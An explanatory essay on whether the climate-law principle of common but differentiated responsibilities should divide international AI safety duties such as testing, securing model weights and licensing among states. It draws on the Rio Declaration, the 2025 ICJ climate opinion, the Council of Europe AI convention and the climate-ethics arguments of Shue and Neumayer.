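# Common but differentiated responsibilities as a principle for AI obligations

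## What the principle says and which AI duties it might divide

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle of international law for problems that no state can solve alone. All states share a duty to deal with the problem, but what each must do, by when, and who pays may differ. The principle developed in treaties on the ozone layer and the climate. Its best-known wordings are in two texts from 1992, Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention, which adds the words "respective capabilities" for what each state is able to do. Scholars have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025), for instance, treats the climate principle as a major example of law that ties duties to capabilities. It is harder to decide whether the principle should also divide the duties that would keep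 advanced AI safe, because a lighter duty for one state may put the others in more danger.

### A common duty, divided

States mostly argue over the differentiated half of the principle, but the common half also has consequences. A state with lighter duties remains a full party to the regime and cannot use its circumstances as a reason to do nothing. In *Untangling the Gordian knot*, a study of the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Oxford international lawyer Lavanya Rajamani (2026) quotes two of the Court's judges who warned that differentiation is no "get-out-of-jail card". *Shifting Traction*, an article on the climate regime, lists economic, historical, social and ecological circumstances that may justify different duties. States still disagree about whether a state has a heavier duty because it did more to cause the harm or because it is better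 able to act.

In this principle, "responsibilities" means tasks, whereas in the law of state responsibility the word refers to what a state owes after it has broken an obligation, which is to stop the breach and make good the injury. Whether a state owes reparation therefore depends on whether it has broken its duties, not on how heavy they are. The International Court of Justice kept the two matters separate. Rajamani reports that it found the rules on state responsibility apply in the same way whatever the status of the injured state, a position that two judges criticised as too narrow. If an AI treaty required stricter testing from the United States than from Kenya, and attackers then misused an American model, the heavier duty alone would not make the United States liable, but a failure to enforce the tests might.

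Trade law has a similar device called "special and differential treatment". Under a 1979 decision, governments may offer developing countries better tariff terms without extending them to everyone, and several trade agreements give those countries longer to comply. Environmental treaties use some of the same techniques, but the trade rules aim at development and do not start from a shared duty to prevent harm. The distinction matters for AI because a claim to cheaper chips or access to models is more like a trade concession than a share in a safety duty, and a government can support either without the other.

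### Where a treaty can differentiate

In a presentation to climate negotiators in Bonn, Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, sorted differential rules by their place in a treaty:

- Main obligations (she calls them central): the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for developed countries and none for developing ones.
- Implementation, meaning the timing or manner of carrying out a duty: the Montreal Protocol of 1987 let developing countries delay its controls on ozone-depleting substances by ten years.
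- Assistance: financial and technological support for developing countries has been a regular feature of environmental treaties since the London Amendments to the Montreal Protocol in 1990, as French and Rajamani note.

Her presentation also has a heading called legal form, for rules that bind some parties but are voluntary or absent for others. This is in effect a difference in the main obligations and can be classed as one.

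The three devices differ widely in what they permit. A state without the main obligation may lawfully keep doing what the others have given up. A state with a later deadline must eventually follow the same rule, and a state that receives help may be bound by it from the start. For a dangerous technology, which device is used could matter more than which states benefit from it.

A treaty must also settle which states fall into which group. Rajamani distinguishes defining groups by objective criteria from listing their members, where states identify themselves or the drafters borrow the membership of another body. An AI treaty could use a criterion such as the computing power on a state's territory, or it could name the states with heavier duties. She argues that differentiation should stop where it begins to detract from the treaty's object and purpose, or once the relevant differences between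 the parties have gone. She concedes that both tests depend on judgement, because parties can read a treaty's purpose broadly or narrowly, and deciding which differences are relevant is a question of values. On the practical side, she notes that tailored duties help to bring every state into a treaty, but favours for some can put off the rest.

### The duties an AI agreement could impose

The term "frontier AI" recurs in proposals for AI agreements. It means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary two years later, so a duty that applies to "frontier" models will cover different systems as the technology advances.

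Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, which a government can find and count more easily than software because they take up space and use a lot of electricity.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. If a developer publishes them (open weights), anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A treaty duty to test models before release therefore protects other states only if it takes effect before the developer publishes the weights.

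Drafters can borrow from several kinds of older treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement alongside the American-Soviet arms treaties and the Washington naval treaty of 1922. The duties below are the most likely to come up in a negotiation, and each is listed with one way it could vary.

| Duty | What a state would have to do | How it could vary between states |
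|---|---|---|
| Refraining from certain training | Forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, or runs that aim at dangerous capabilities | A ban for most states and a permit for a few; different ceilings |
| Licensing | Make companies obtain permission before they train or release a frontier model | A later start; a regional licensing body in place of a national one |
| Testing | Require checks for dangerous capabilities before release | The same tests, with a foreign institute doing the work where a state has none |
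| Securing model weights | Make developers guard unpublished weights against theft | The same standard, with paid help to reach it |
| Reporting incidents | Inform other states or a common body of accidents and serious misuse | Simpler or less frequent routine reports |
| Admitting inspectors | Let outside inspectors into data centres and laboratories | More visits where there is more compute |
| Paying | Fund inspections, testing and help for other states | Shares that rise with income or with frontier activity |
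| Sharing benefits | Give others access to models, compute, skills or revenue | Some states give and others receive |

Identical treaty wording would still burden states very unequally. A state with no frontier developer and no large data centre would give up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling on training, and its licensing office would have little to do. That inequality comes from the states' different circumstances and needs no principle of differentiation. The principle becomes relevant when a treaty treats two states differently in the same situation, for example by letting a poorer state host a large training run under weaker security.

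Unlike the other duties, payment and benefit-sharing make sense only if they vary between states, because a fund into which every state pays the same sum and from which every state draws the same sum would achieve nothing. Testing and the protection of model weights are difficult to differentiate. A thief, for example, needs only one badly guarded copy of the weights, wherever it is.

States would also have to pass most of these duties on to companies. If a treaty required the United States to report incidents, for example, the government would need a way to make AI companies hand over what they know. In October 2026 three American agencies issued ten recommendations, none of them binding, on how developers should handle incidents that occur while they train or test advanced AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's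 digest. The White House separately called on AI companies to disclose incidents at once.

### The law in December 2026

No global treaty with binding duties specific to AI appears to be in force. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion and creates no such duties. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, but it binds no state.

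The nearest thing to a binding instrument is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Although binding in form, it has not entered into force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the status page of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the EU's was still the only ratification.

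Signing still has some effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal.

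The treaty is also not global. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations may sign. China and India are not among them and could join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

The convention differentiates between levels of risk. In the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), Article 1(2) requires measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16(2) applies the same approach to risk management. The Council of Europe's commentary explains that each party must fit its measures to the risk an AI system poses in a given setting. A system that screens asylum claims would thus call for stricter measures than one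 that recommends films, in both Albania and the United States. The required measures do not depend on a state's wealth or on how much frontier AI its companies have built.

A few provisions do distinguish between parties, on other grounds:

- States outside the Council of Europe pay individually towards the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, because the members already pay through the organisation's ordinary budget.
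- Federal states may enter a reservation where their constitutions leave the subject to provinces or regions.
- Every party may choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for public authorities. It can apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared that it would do the former and Ukraine the latter, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

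The choice over private companies comes closest to differentiated responsibilities, since it lets duties vary from state to state. But every party has this choice on the same terms, and the outcome depends on a government's preference about regulation rather than the state's means or its part in creating the risk. The convention's provisions on assistance are limited. Parties should support states that have not yet joined, but according to the commentary this support need not be financial.

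The convention covers few of the duties in the table. It requires testing before first use "where appropriate", and it obliges parties to consider bans on certain uses of AI. It sets no ceiling on training and provides for no foreign inspectors. It does not cover national defence, a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. That seems right for the risks of frontier AI, which private companies develop and test well before release.

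*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing international law already obliges states to regulate AI, and that scientific uncertainty about the size of the threat does not excuse inaction. On this view, a state must provide remedies where AI violates the right to life, and must investigate and prosecute those at fault. If courts accepted this argument, states would have a common duty of sorts, but they would still need an agreement to divide the work.

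### Five positions and what divides them

Proposals for such an agreement fall into five positions. The first gives heavier duties to the states whose companies and laboratories create the risk. The second gives them to the states with the money, expertise and compute to perform them, regardless of who created the risk. Many developing countries take a third position, which starts from their own needs, and ask for time, help and access to the technology. The fourth position opposes the first three and holds that core safety duties should be identical for every state, however payment and assistance are arranged. The fifth would reserve advanced AI for a few states under special duties and have the rest forgo it, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states.

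Much of the disagreement is about facts. A rule based on contribution needs a way to measure it, and AI has no obvious counterpart to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The case for identical duties is strongest if one careless state can endanger all the others, and weaker if the danger comes mainly from a handful of developers in two or three countries. Supporters of differentiation say it gets states to join treaties they would otherwise stay out of; the ozone and climate treaties offer some evidence on this, but it is mixed. And since companies would carry out most of the duties, any division between states has to account for the fact that a company can train a model in one country, store the weights in another and sell access everywhere.

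## How the principle entered treaties and what legal force it has

Governments first wrote common but differentiated responsibilities into a general declaration in 1992. They already disagreed about why rich countries should do more, and they agreed on wording that leaves the reason open. As a result, supporters of very different AI rules can now cite the same text.

### From Stockholm to Rio

Governments adopted the Stockholm Declaration in 1972, at the first large UN conference on the environment. In Principle 23, they warned that standards valid for the most advanced countries may be inappropriate in developing countries and carry an "unwarranted social cost" there. This is the closest the declaration comes to a general rule that rich states should do more than poor ones. A poor state could use the principle to defend a lighter standard for itself, but not to demand a heavier one from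 other states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 became the first working model of differentiated duties.

In December 1989 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a second environmental conference, in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. *Stockholm Declaration* (2014), a commentary, recounts that resolution 44/228 asked the conference to examine whether states could draw up "general rights and obligations" in this field. The Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, had submitted a draft resolution that named developed countries' production and consumption patterns as the main cause of environmental decline. In the final resolution, the Assembly affirmed that the countries causing global environmental damage must bear responsibility for dealing with it, according to both the damage and their capabilities.

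The preparatory talks began with a quarrel over what kind of document to write. Chee (2012) reports in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* that Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia wanted a short, inspirational "Earth Charter". A Canadian delegate wanted one that a child could hang over the bed, and the Group of 77's spokesman replied that millions of children in developing countries had no bed. Chee writes for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, joined Malaysia's delegation at Rio and plainly sympathises with the developing countries, but the surviving draft supports her account of how much they gave up.

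China and the Group of 77 submitted that draft, the *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development* (United Nations, 1992), on 19 March 1992. Its Principle 7 was much blunter than the version governments adopted in June.

| Point | Draft of March 1992 | Principle 7 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the damage | Unsustainable production and consumption, "particularly in developed countries" | "Different contributions" by states; no further explanation |
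| The past | Developed countries' "main historical and current responsibility" | No mention of history |
| Ability to act | Developed countries' "capability to address this common concern" | "The technologies and financial resources they command" |
| What developed countries must do | Provide new and additional money, and technology on preferential terms | Acknowledge a responsibility in the pursuit of sustainable development |

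Chee reports that the Group of 77 kept its text out of the informal consultations because it expected developed countries to refuse it, and that some hoped to leave the matter to the summit. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the preparatory committee, insisted on a complete text before the summit and wrote a compromise. Delegates then spent four to five hours on it behind closed doors. The United States, Japan and a few other industrialised countries had at first rejected the principle altogether. Developing countries answered that it drew on language every state had accepted in 1989.

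### What states agreed to in Principle 7

Principle 7 first sets out the responsibility that all states share, including poor ones. They "shall cooperate in a spirit of global partnership" to conserve, protect and restore the Earth's ecosystem.

The drafters then explained that states' shared responsibilities differ because states have made "different contributions to global environmental degradation". This contribution ground is the only reason they gave here. The phrase does not specify dates or a unit of measurement, so a reader can include past damage or count only present damage, and can compare countries by total or per-person damage.

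In the closing sentence of Principle 7, only developed countries acknowledge a responsibility, and they give two grounds for it: the strain their societies put on the environment worldwide, and the money and technology at their disposal. The sentence does not rank these two grounds, contribution to the problem and capacity to address it. This causes no difficulty while the biggest polluters are also the richest states, but Principle 7 does not settle which ground prevails when they lead to different obligations, as they often do in AI. A rich state with no frontier developer of its own would owe more on the basis of capacity but little or nothing extra on the basis of contribution.

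Developed countries also chose carefully what to acknowledge. They accepted a responsibility "in the international pursuit of sustainable development", which is a future task, and not responsibility for the damage. The declaration deals with liability separately in Principle 13, where states promised only to develop the law further (Centre for International Law, *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, 1992).

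At the last plenary session, the United States filed a written interpretive statement on Principle 7. According to a summary in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, the United States rejected any reading of the principle that would imply that it accepted international obligations or liabilities, or any reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries. It accepted a special leadership role for developed countries because of their industrial development, experience with environmental policy, wealth and technical expertise. The United States was therefore willing to lead on the basis of its capacity, but not as a debt for past pollution.

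### "Respective capabilities" and the climate convention

Governments negotiated the climate convention alongside the Rio Declaration and adopted it in May 1992, a month before the summit. In the preamble, they noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. This supports basing differentiated responsibilities on contribution to the problem, but a preamble imposes no duties, and the articles are more cautiously worded.

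Under Article 3(1), the parties should protect the climate system equitably, in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities and "respective capabilities", and developed countries should accordingly take the lead. Including capabilities let a government that denied any debt for past emissions accept a leading role because of its wealth and skill. It also made the division of duties easier to revise, since a country's capabilities may change a great deal within a generation, while its total past emissions can never shrink.

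The drafters did not say which ground the word "Accordingly" refers to. Countries agreed that developed countries should lead but disagreed on whether this was because of historical responsibility, stronger capabilities or both, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a brief from the Canadian think tank IISD that cites the American climate negotiator Susan Biniaz. Negotiators often use such ambiguous wording. *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016) collects more than thirty drafting devices from the climate talks, including compromise wording and formulas that let a government go along with a result without giving up its position.

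The opening words of Article 3, known as the chapeau, weaken the principle further. The parties "shall be guided, inter alia", by the principles that follow. "Guided" means that parties take the principles into account when carrying out other duties, and "inter alia" ("among other things") allows for considerations not on the list. The chapeau also refers to "Parties" rather than "States", which makes it harder to argue that Article 3 records a general law binding countries outside the convention. The United States had pressed for these limits.

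The duties are in Article 4. Article 4(1) requires all parties to compile inventories of their emissions, publish programmes for limiting them and cooperate on technology. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that these commitments are legally binding, and that a party which fails to produce an inventory or a programme is in breach. In practice the parties have varied how often each group reports. Those in Annex I, a list of developed countries and former communist economies, submit inventories every year, while the rest update theirs in reports every two years. An AI treaty could likewise let some states submit routine reports less often without excusing any state from reporting.

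Article 4(2) adds duties for Annex I parties alone. They must adopt policies that limit their emissions and report on them, with the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels. The Court held that these duties are binding too, and that adopting a policy as a formality is not enough, because the policy must be able to achieve its goal.

Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. The article also recognises development and the eradication of poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". A developing country can read the first part as a legal condition, under which it has no duty to act without the money, while a donor can read it as a prediction that unfunded promises will not be kept. Treating funding as a legal condition is tolerable for a problem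 that builds up over decades, but in an AI treaty it would allow a state still waiting for its funds to delay securing a dangerous model, leaving every other state exposed.

### A treaty rule, a guide or custom

Article 4(2) binds its parties because they consented to it. The principle's legal force is less clear where no treaty spells it out. There, it would bind states only if it were customary law, which forms when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

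The diplomatic record suggests otherwise. In a later round of UN talks on putting the Rio commitments into effect, the United States and Norway objected to a reference to the principle that the Group of 77 had proposed. Delegates then changed it to refer to the principle "as stated in Principle 7", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The dispute returned twenty years after Rio. Third World Network's *RIO+20 Update No. 13* (2012) reproduces a negotiating text in which the Group of 77 wanted sustainable development to proceed in accordance with the principle, while the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union asked to delete those words. The governments reaffirmed the principle elsewhere in their final declaration, again by reference to Principle 7. The disputed paragraph covered the economic and social sides of development as well as the environment, so the objectors may have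 opposed extending the principle to new fields more than the principle itself. That objection would still make it harder to apply the principle to AI.

Legal scholars also question the principle's content. In *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*, Rajamani found that states agree that they have common but differentiated responsibilities, but agree little on the formula for dividing them. Christopher Stone, an American legal scholar, argued in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* (2004) that the word "differentiated" conveys little, because almost every agreement treats its parties differently in some respect. He called the principle neither universal nor self-evident. His objection has force, because ordinary bargaining also produces different terms. A powerful state will often get better ones, and a poor state may get money for its signature. The principle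 adds something only if it can be used to show that one division of duties is fairer than another, and states would first have to agree on the basis for that judgment.

In a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations. The principle does help to interpret treaties and determine the content of customary rules, the Court held, even where a treaty does not mention it. The Court also called it an expression of equity and a "core guiding principle" for carrying out the climate treaties. The opinion does not bind states, but governments and courts treat the Court's reading of the law as authoritative.

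This gives the principle more reach than the chapeau to Article 3 might suggest, though less force than a rule of customary law. The Court found that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm and the duty to cooperate are both customary law, but it did not say the same of common but differentiated responsibilities.

The Court also accepted both grounds, holding that the burdens of climate action should reflect past and present contributions to emissions as well as current capabilities and national circumstances. It went further than Principle 7 by referring openly to the "historical responsibility of certain States". But it refused to apply the "polluter pays" principle, because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. A state's past contribution can therefore raise the standard it has to meet, but does not by itself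 create a duty to pay.

The Court moved away from fixed lists of developed and developing states and described a spectrum from the most developed to the least. It placed between them states that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. The description fits China, though the Court named no country. The Paris Agreement of 2015 had added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle, and the Court concluded from them that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". This reasoning would not support a government that claimed a lighter duty in an AI treaty because of its income in 1992.

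### An attempt in health law

Governments have recently tried to extend the principle beyond environmental law. After the Covid-19 pandemic, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a treaty on preparing for the next one. The "zero draft" of February 2023 listed common but differentiated responsibilities among its guiding principles. States with more pandemic-related resources, including the capacity to manufacture vaccines and medicines, were to bear correspondingly more responsibility where appropriate. The draft based the principle on capacity and the special needs of developing countries, and did not mention who had caused past outbreaks.

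Developing countries supported the principle. The United States and other high-income countries objected, although the draft relied on the same justification the United States had been willing to accept at Rio. Their resistance suggests that the phrase itself had become a problem, because it is associated with thirty years of climate disputes.

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 without the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". The text instead lists equity as a goal and principle, states in its preamble that differences in development lead to different capacities, and promises developing countries support. It also provides for a system in which states share samples of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers are to aim, in a pandemic emergency, to make 20 per cent of their production of the relevant vaccines, tests and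 treatments available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Much of what the principle's supporters wanted was assistance, and some of that survived under other names, but they lost a general principle that they could have invoked in later disputes about who owes more. AI negotiators who care mainly about help with testing or access to compute may get further by asking for those things directly.

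### Due diligence, with or without an AI treaty

Customary law already contains a duty that varies with a state's means. A state must use due diligence, or reasonable care, to prevent activities on its territory or under its control from causing significant harm to the environment of other states, but it does not have to succeed. In the Court's opinion, this requires laws, a system of enforcement and enough vigilance to make them work. The state must also assess the risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult others.

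The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more care a state must reasonably take. The standard also depends on the state's capability, and the Court drew on common but differentiated responsibilities in assessing this. A state must use "all the means at its disposal", and a state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions has more of them. The Court took this point from the law of the sea and from earlier work by the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law. A country must do more as it develops, but limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

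The duty of due diligence that applies to climate grew out of the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters and the Court held that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. Nothing in that rule confines it to pollution. If it covers dangerous AI, then *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is right that states already have to regulate the technology, and what each must do would differ from the start. The United States, with several frontier developers, specialist agencies and a large pool of experts, would have to check dangerous models closely. A country with one rented data centre might meet the standard with a basic law, a contact point and a request for foreign help. Both governments would be bound even though private companies build the models, because due diligence extends to private operators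 and matters most where they carry out the activity.

Scientific uncertainty would not fully excuse a state either. The Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But the Court based the demanding standard in its climate opinion on a risk it called "indisputably established", which decades of joint scientific assessments supported. Experts disagree far more about the gravest dangers of AI, so a court would probably require less of states.

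A more basic obstacle is that the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, on which the Court relied for the link to capability, cover harm through "physical consequences". An explosion at a chemical plant after an AI-assisted cyberattack might qualify, but fraud, election interference or a fall in wages abroad would be hard to include. Another is that states disagree on whether a binding duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace, where many serious AI incidents would begin. A broader reading of *Corfu Channel* could extend the duty beyond physical harm, but it would hardly settle the disagreement over cyberspace.

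Flexibility also has a drawback. The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it. If thieves copied the weights of a powerful model from a poorly guarded data centre in such a country, a court might well find that the government did what it could. Victims elsewhere would then have no claim against that government, even though the model would be just as dangerous as one stolen from California.

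Finally, due diligence is mostly a standard for judging conduct in a particular case, often after something has gone wrong. It can establish that a government was careless, but it cannot set in advance how much compute a government should permit, which tests it should require or how many foreign inspectors it should admit. States would still have to negotiate those terms.

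## The view that states creating the risk should carry the heavier duties

Supporters of the contribution ground would impose stricter rules and a larger share of the costs on states whose companies and laboratories create the danger. The argument comes from climate ethics, where its defenders developed it in detail and answered the main objections. Only part of it carries over to AI. It is a good argument for placing heavier duties on states that host risky activity now, but a weaker one for claiming that they owe a debt for what their companies did years ago.

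### Why those who cause a problem should pay for it

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the American philosopher Henry Shue starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. The rule discourages people from making messes that do more harm than good, since whoever benefits also has to clean up. It is also fair, because someone who keeps the benefit and leaves the mess to others gains at their expense and without their consent.

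Shue derives a principle of equity from this. When a party has taken an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took. He considers the ozone layer and the climate the clearest cases, because industrialisation made the North rich while the damage fell on everyone. His argument therefore requires that the polluter gained from the damage as well as causing it, and that the people who bore the damage did not agree to it.

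Rich countries answer that poor countries also benefited from the medicines and technologies that industrial societies developed. Shue replies that poor countries mostly paid for these things, often by going into debt.

The best-known principle related to this argument is the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, adopted in 1974. Its defenders disagree about what it means. Shue considers it much weaker than his own principle because it only requires producers to include the cost of pollution in their prices from now on. Eric Neumayer's *In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions* (2000) interprets it as a duty on those who caused the damage to compensate for it. A government could accept the principle as Shue reads it and still owe nothing for the past. Since the International Court of Justice declined to apply the principle between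 states under the climate treaties, the contribution ground has to rely mainly on the moral argument.

Neumayer, of the London School of Economics, also turned that argument into a calculation. He would give every person an equal share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, wherever and whenever they live. A country's "historical emission debt" is the amount it has emitted beyond its population's share:

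Debt = the sum, over all years counted, of [the country's emissions − (the country's population ÷ world population) × world emissions]

Both emission figures include only gas still in the atmosphere at the end of the period, so old emissions gradually drop out. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people and 20 per cent of its emissions in a given year would add 15 per cent of that year's remaining emissions to its debt. Countries that emitted less than their population share hold credits, and debts and credits sum to zero worldwide. Debtors would repay over an agreed number of years by accepting fewer emission rights than their population would otherwise give them.

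Neumayer gives three reasons for counting past emissions: warming depends on the accumulated stock of gas rather than any one year's emissions, the polluter should pay, and people born later or elsewhere should have the same opportunity to use the atmosphere. The figures he cites explain why developing countries like the rule and rich countries resist it. Developed countries had about 21 per cent of the world's population but had caused 85.9 per cent of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1800. In one estimate, a 16.5 per cent cut in global emissions by 2020 would cost them $119 billion if emission rights followed existing emissions, and $914 billion if every person received an equal share. Counting past emissions would cost them still more. He did not expect any treaty to apply his rule strictly, but he denied that political resistance shows a principle to be wrong.

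### Ignorance, dead emitters and states as debtors

Most past emitters did not know that they were doing harm. Neumayer accepts that the public and politicians became aware of the greenhouse effect only in the mid-1980s, although a scientist had described it in 1896. Shue replies that critics who raise this objection confuse responsibility with punishment. It would be unfair to punish the owners of early coal-burning factories, for instance by charging them double or triple damages, but people are often responsible for harm they could not foresee. He argues that if one group could make problems and leave another to solve them, the second would in effect be the first's servants. Neumayer opposes even partly excusing emitters for their ignorance, because his rule divides a shared resource without assigning blame.

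Shue's reply supports a duty to clean up better than it supports his principle's description of the advantage as "unfair". A factory owner in 1850 who could not have known about warming did gain at other people's expense, but it is hard to call that taking an unfair advantage. The charge is much more convincing against countries that kept emitting after they knew.

Another objection is that many of the emitters are dead, and nobody should have to answer for a stranger's acts. Shue accepts that principle but denies that the generations of a rich society are strangers to one another. He argues that a child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because earlier Belgians had industrialised. Neumayer adds that a country can remain accountable for acts after the people who committed them have died. His example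 is that young Germans accept that their country must answer for Nazi crimes without accepting personal blame for them, though he says that emissions are not comparable to genocide.

A final objection is that states are not persons. People drove the cars, and when a state pays, the money comes from its citizens, including poor people who emitted very little. Yet people accept in other matters that a state outlives its members. Taxpayers repay bonds that earlier governments issued, and a new government must honour its predecessor's treaties. Neumayer considers changing borders a smaller difficulty, because the borders of most large past emitters have been fairly stable and a new state can answer for emissions from its present territory. These replies justify charging the state. How it divides the cost among its citizens is a separate question of fairness, and recovering the money through a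 tax on bread would be unfair.

### The fallback: those who benefited should pay

Shue and Neumayer both argue that when the original emitters are dead, people who enjoy the wealth that past emissions produced should help with the damage, even if they emitted nothing themselves. Göran Duus-Otterström (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, uses the same argument against the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who holds that emissions before 1990 are morally unimportant for today's climate duties.

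Neumayer supports the link between emissions and wealth with a study of eleven world regions, in which contributions to carbon dioxide explained about two thirds of the variation in income per head in 1990. This does not show how much of a country's income is due to its past emissions, because there are only eleven observations and wealth also leads people to burn more fuel.

There is also the philosophical difficulty that today's Belgians would not exist without industrialisation, since different people would have met and had different children. They therefore cannot say that they would have been poorer without it. Shue's comparison of Belgium with Bangladesh avoids this problem because it measures the benefit against what other living people have rather than against a different past.

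The fallback also changes which countries owe the most. A country that grew rich by trading with industrial neighbours might owe a great deal, while one whose heavy industry polluted for decades and then collapsed might owe little. Duties would then depend on something close to ability to pay rather than on contribution.

### How much of the argument applies to AI

Neumayer's first reason for counting past emissions largely does not apply to AI. Carbon dioxide from an old power station is still warming the planet, but an old training run does no continuing harm by itself, and a developer can remove the danger from an unpublished model by deleting it. AI has already caused some harm; *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, from Homeland Security Newswire, cites cancer-detection systems that were trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South. But the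 gravest risks would come mostly from models that do not exist yet.

Part of a state's contribution to AI risk persists, because its companies cannot recall published model weights and a published training method stays available to anyone with enough compute. But this risk does not accumulate as carbon does. The first public copy of a dangerous model adds far more risk than the thousandth, and the model's danger may fall as defences improve or rise if someone finds a new way to use it.

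Neumayer's argument for equal shares does not transfer to AI either. Each person can claim a share of the atmosphere because it can absorb some gas safely. There is no comparable safe quantity of stolen weights or escaped agents to divide, so a state that has never endangered anyone has not thereby gained a right to do so. Shue's essay on climate justice, *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably* (2015), also opposes such claims, criticising the assumption of a licence to develop as well as the denial of historical responsibility.

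Open weights also weaken his reply about shared benefits. Poor countries had to buy the products of industrialisation, but a hospital in Ghana can download an open model for free. If the model later helps criminals to attack that hospital, the developer's country has imposed a harm but also provided a benefit. A fair account would have to count that benefit in the country's favour, at least for models whose developers had tested them properly.

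On the other hand, the objections from ignorance and death are much weaker for AI. The companies that built the frontier models still exist, and most of the people who made the decisions are alive. They also had warning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Developers now publish findings about their models' capabilities, including dangerous ones. A government that reads these findings cannot later claim that the general kind of harm was unforeseeable, though it may still be surprised by a particular accident.

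Shue's point about incentives may be even stronger for AI than for climate policy, because a charge imposed now can still influence a developer planning next year's training run, while it is too late to deter a factory owner of 1850.

### Four ways in which a state can contribute

"Contribution" covers several kinds of conduct, which call for different duties:

- **Hosting developers.** A government lets companies train models with dangerous capabilities on its territory. It would have to license and monitor that training, and the duty would begin well before release because a model can cause harm during training.
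- **Letting weights spread.** A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or guards them so poorly that thieves copy them. The government would have to require tests before publication and protection against theft.
- **Hosting misuse.** People in one country use a model, perhaps a foreign one, to attack people in another. Their government would have to investigate, prosecute and cut off access. A state with no AI industry could therefore have a serious duty of this kind.
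- **Adding to competitive pressure.** A government subsidises a race or relaxes its safety rules, and rivals abroad cut corners to keep up. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that new models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba intensified the competition with OpenAI and Google.

Competitive pressure is the weakest basis for a treaty duty. Washington and Beijing can each say the other started the race, and a company puts pressure on its rivals even by selling a safe and popular product. A treaty could still address particular government acts, such as exempting a national champion from testing. The other three bases are also hard to measure, but an inspector would at least know what to look for.

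Private companies do most of these things. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own officials and agencies, and for private actors it instructs or controls. It answers for other private conduct only if it breached its duty of due diligence.

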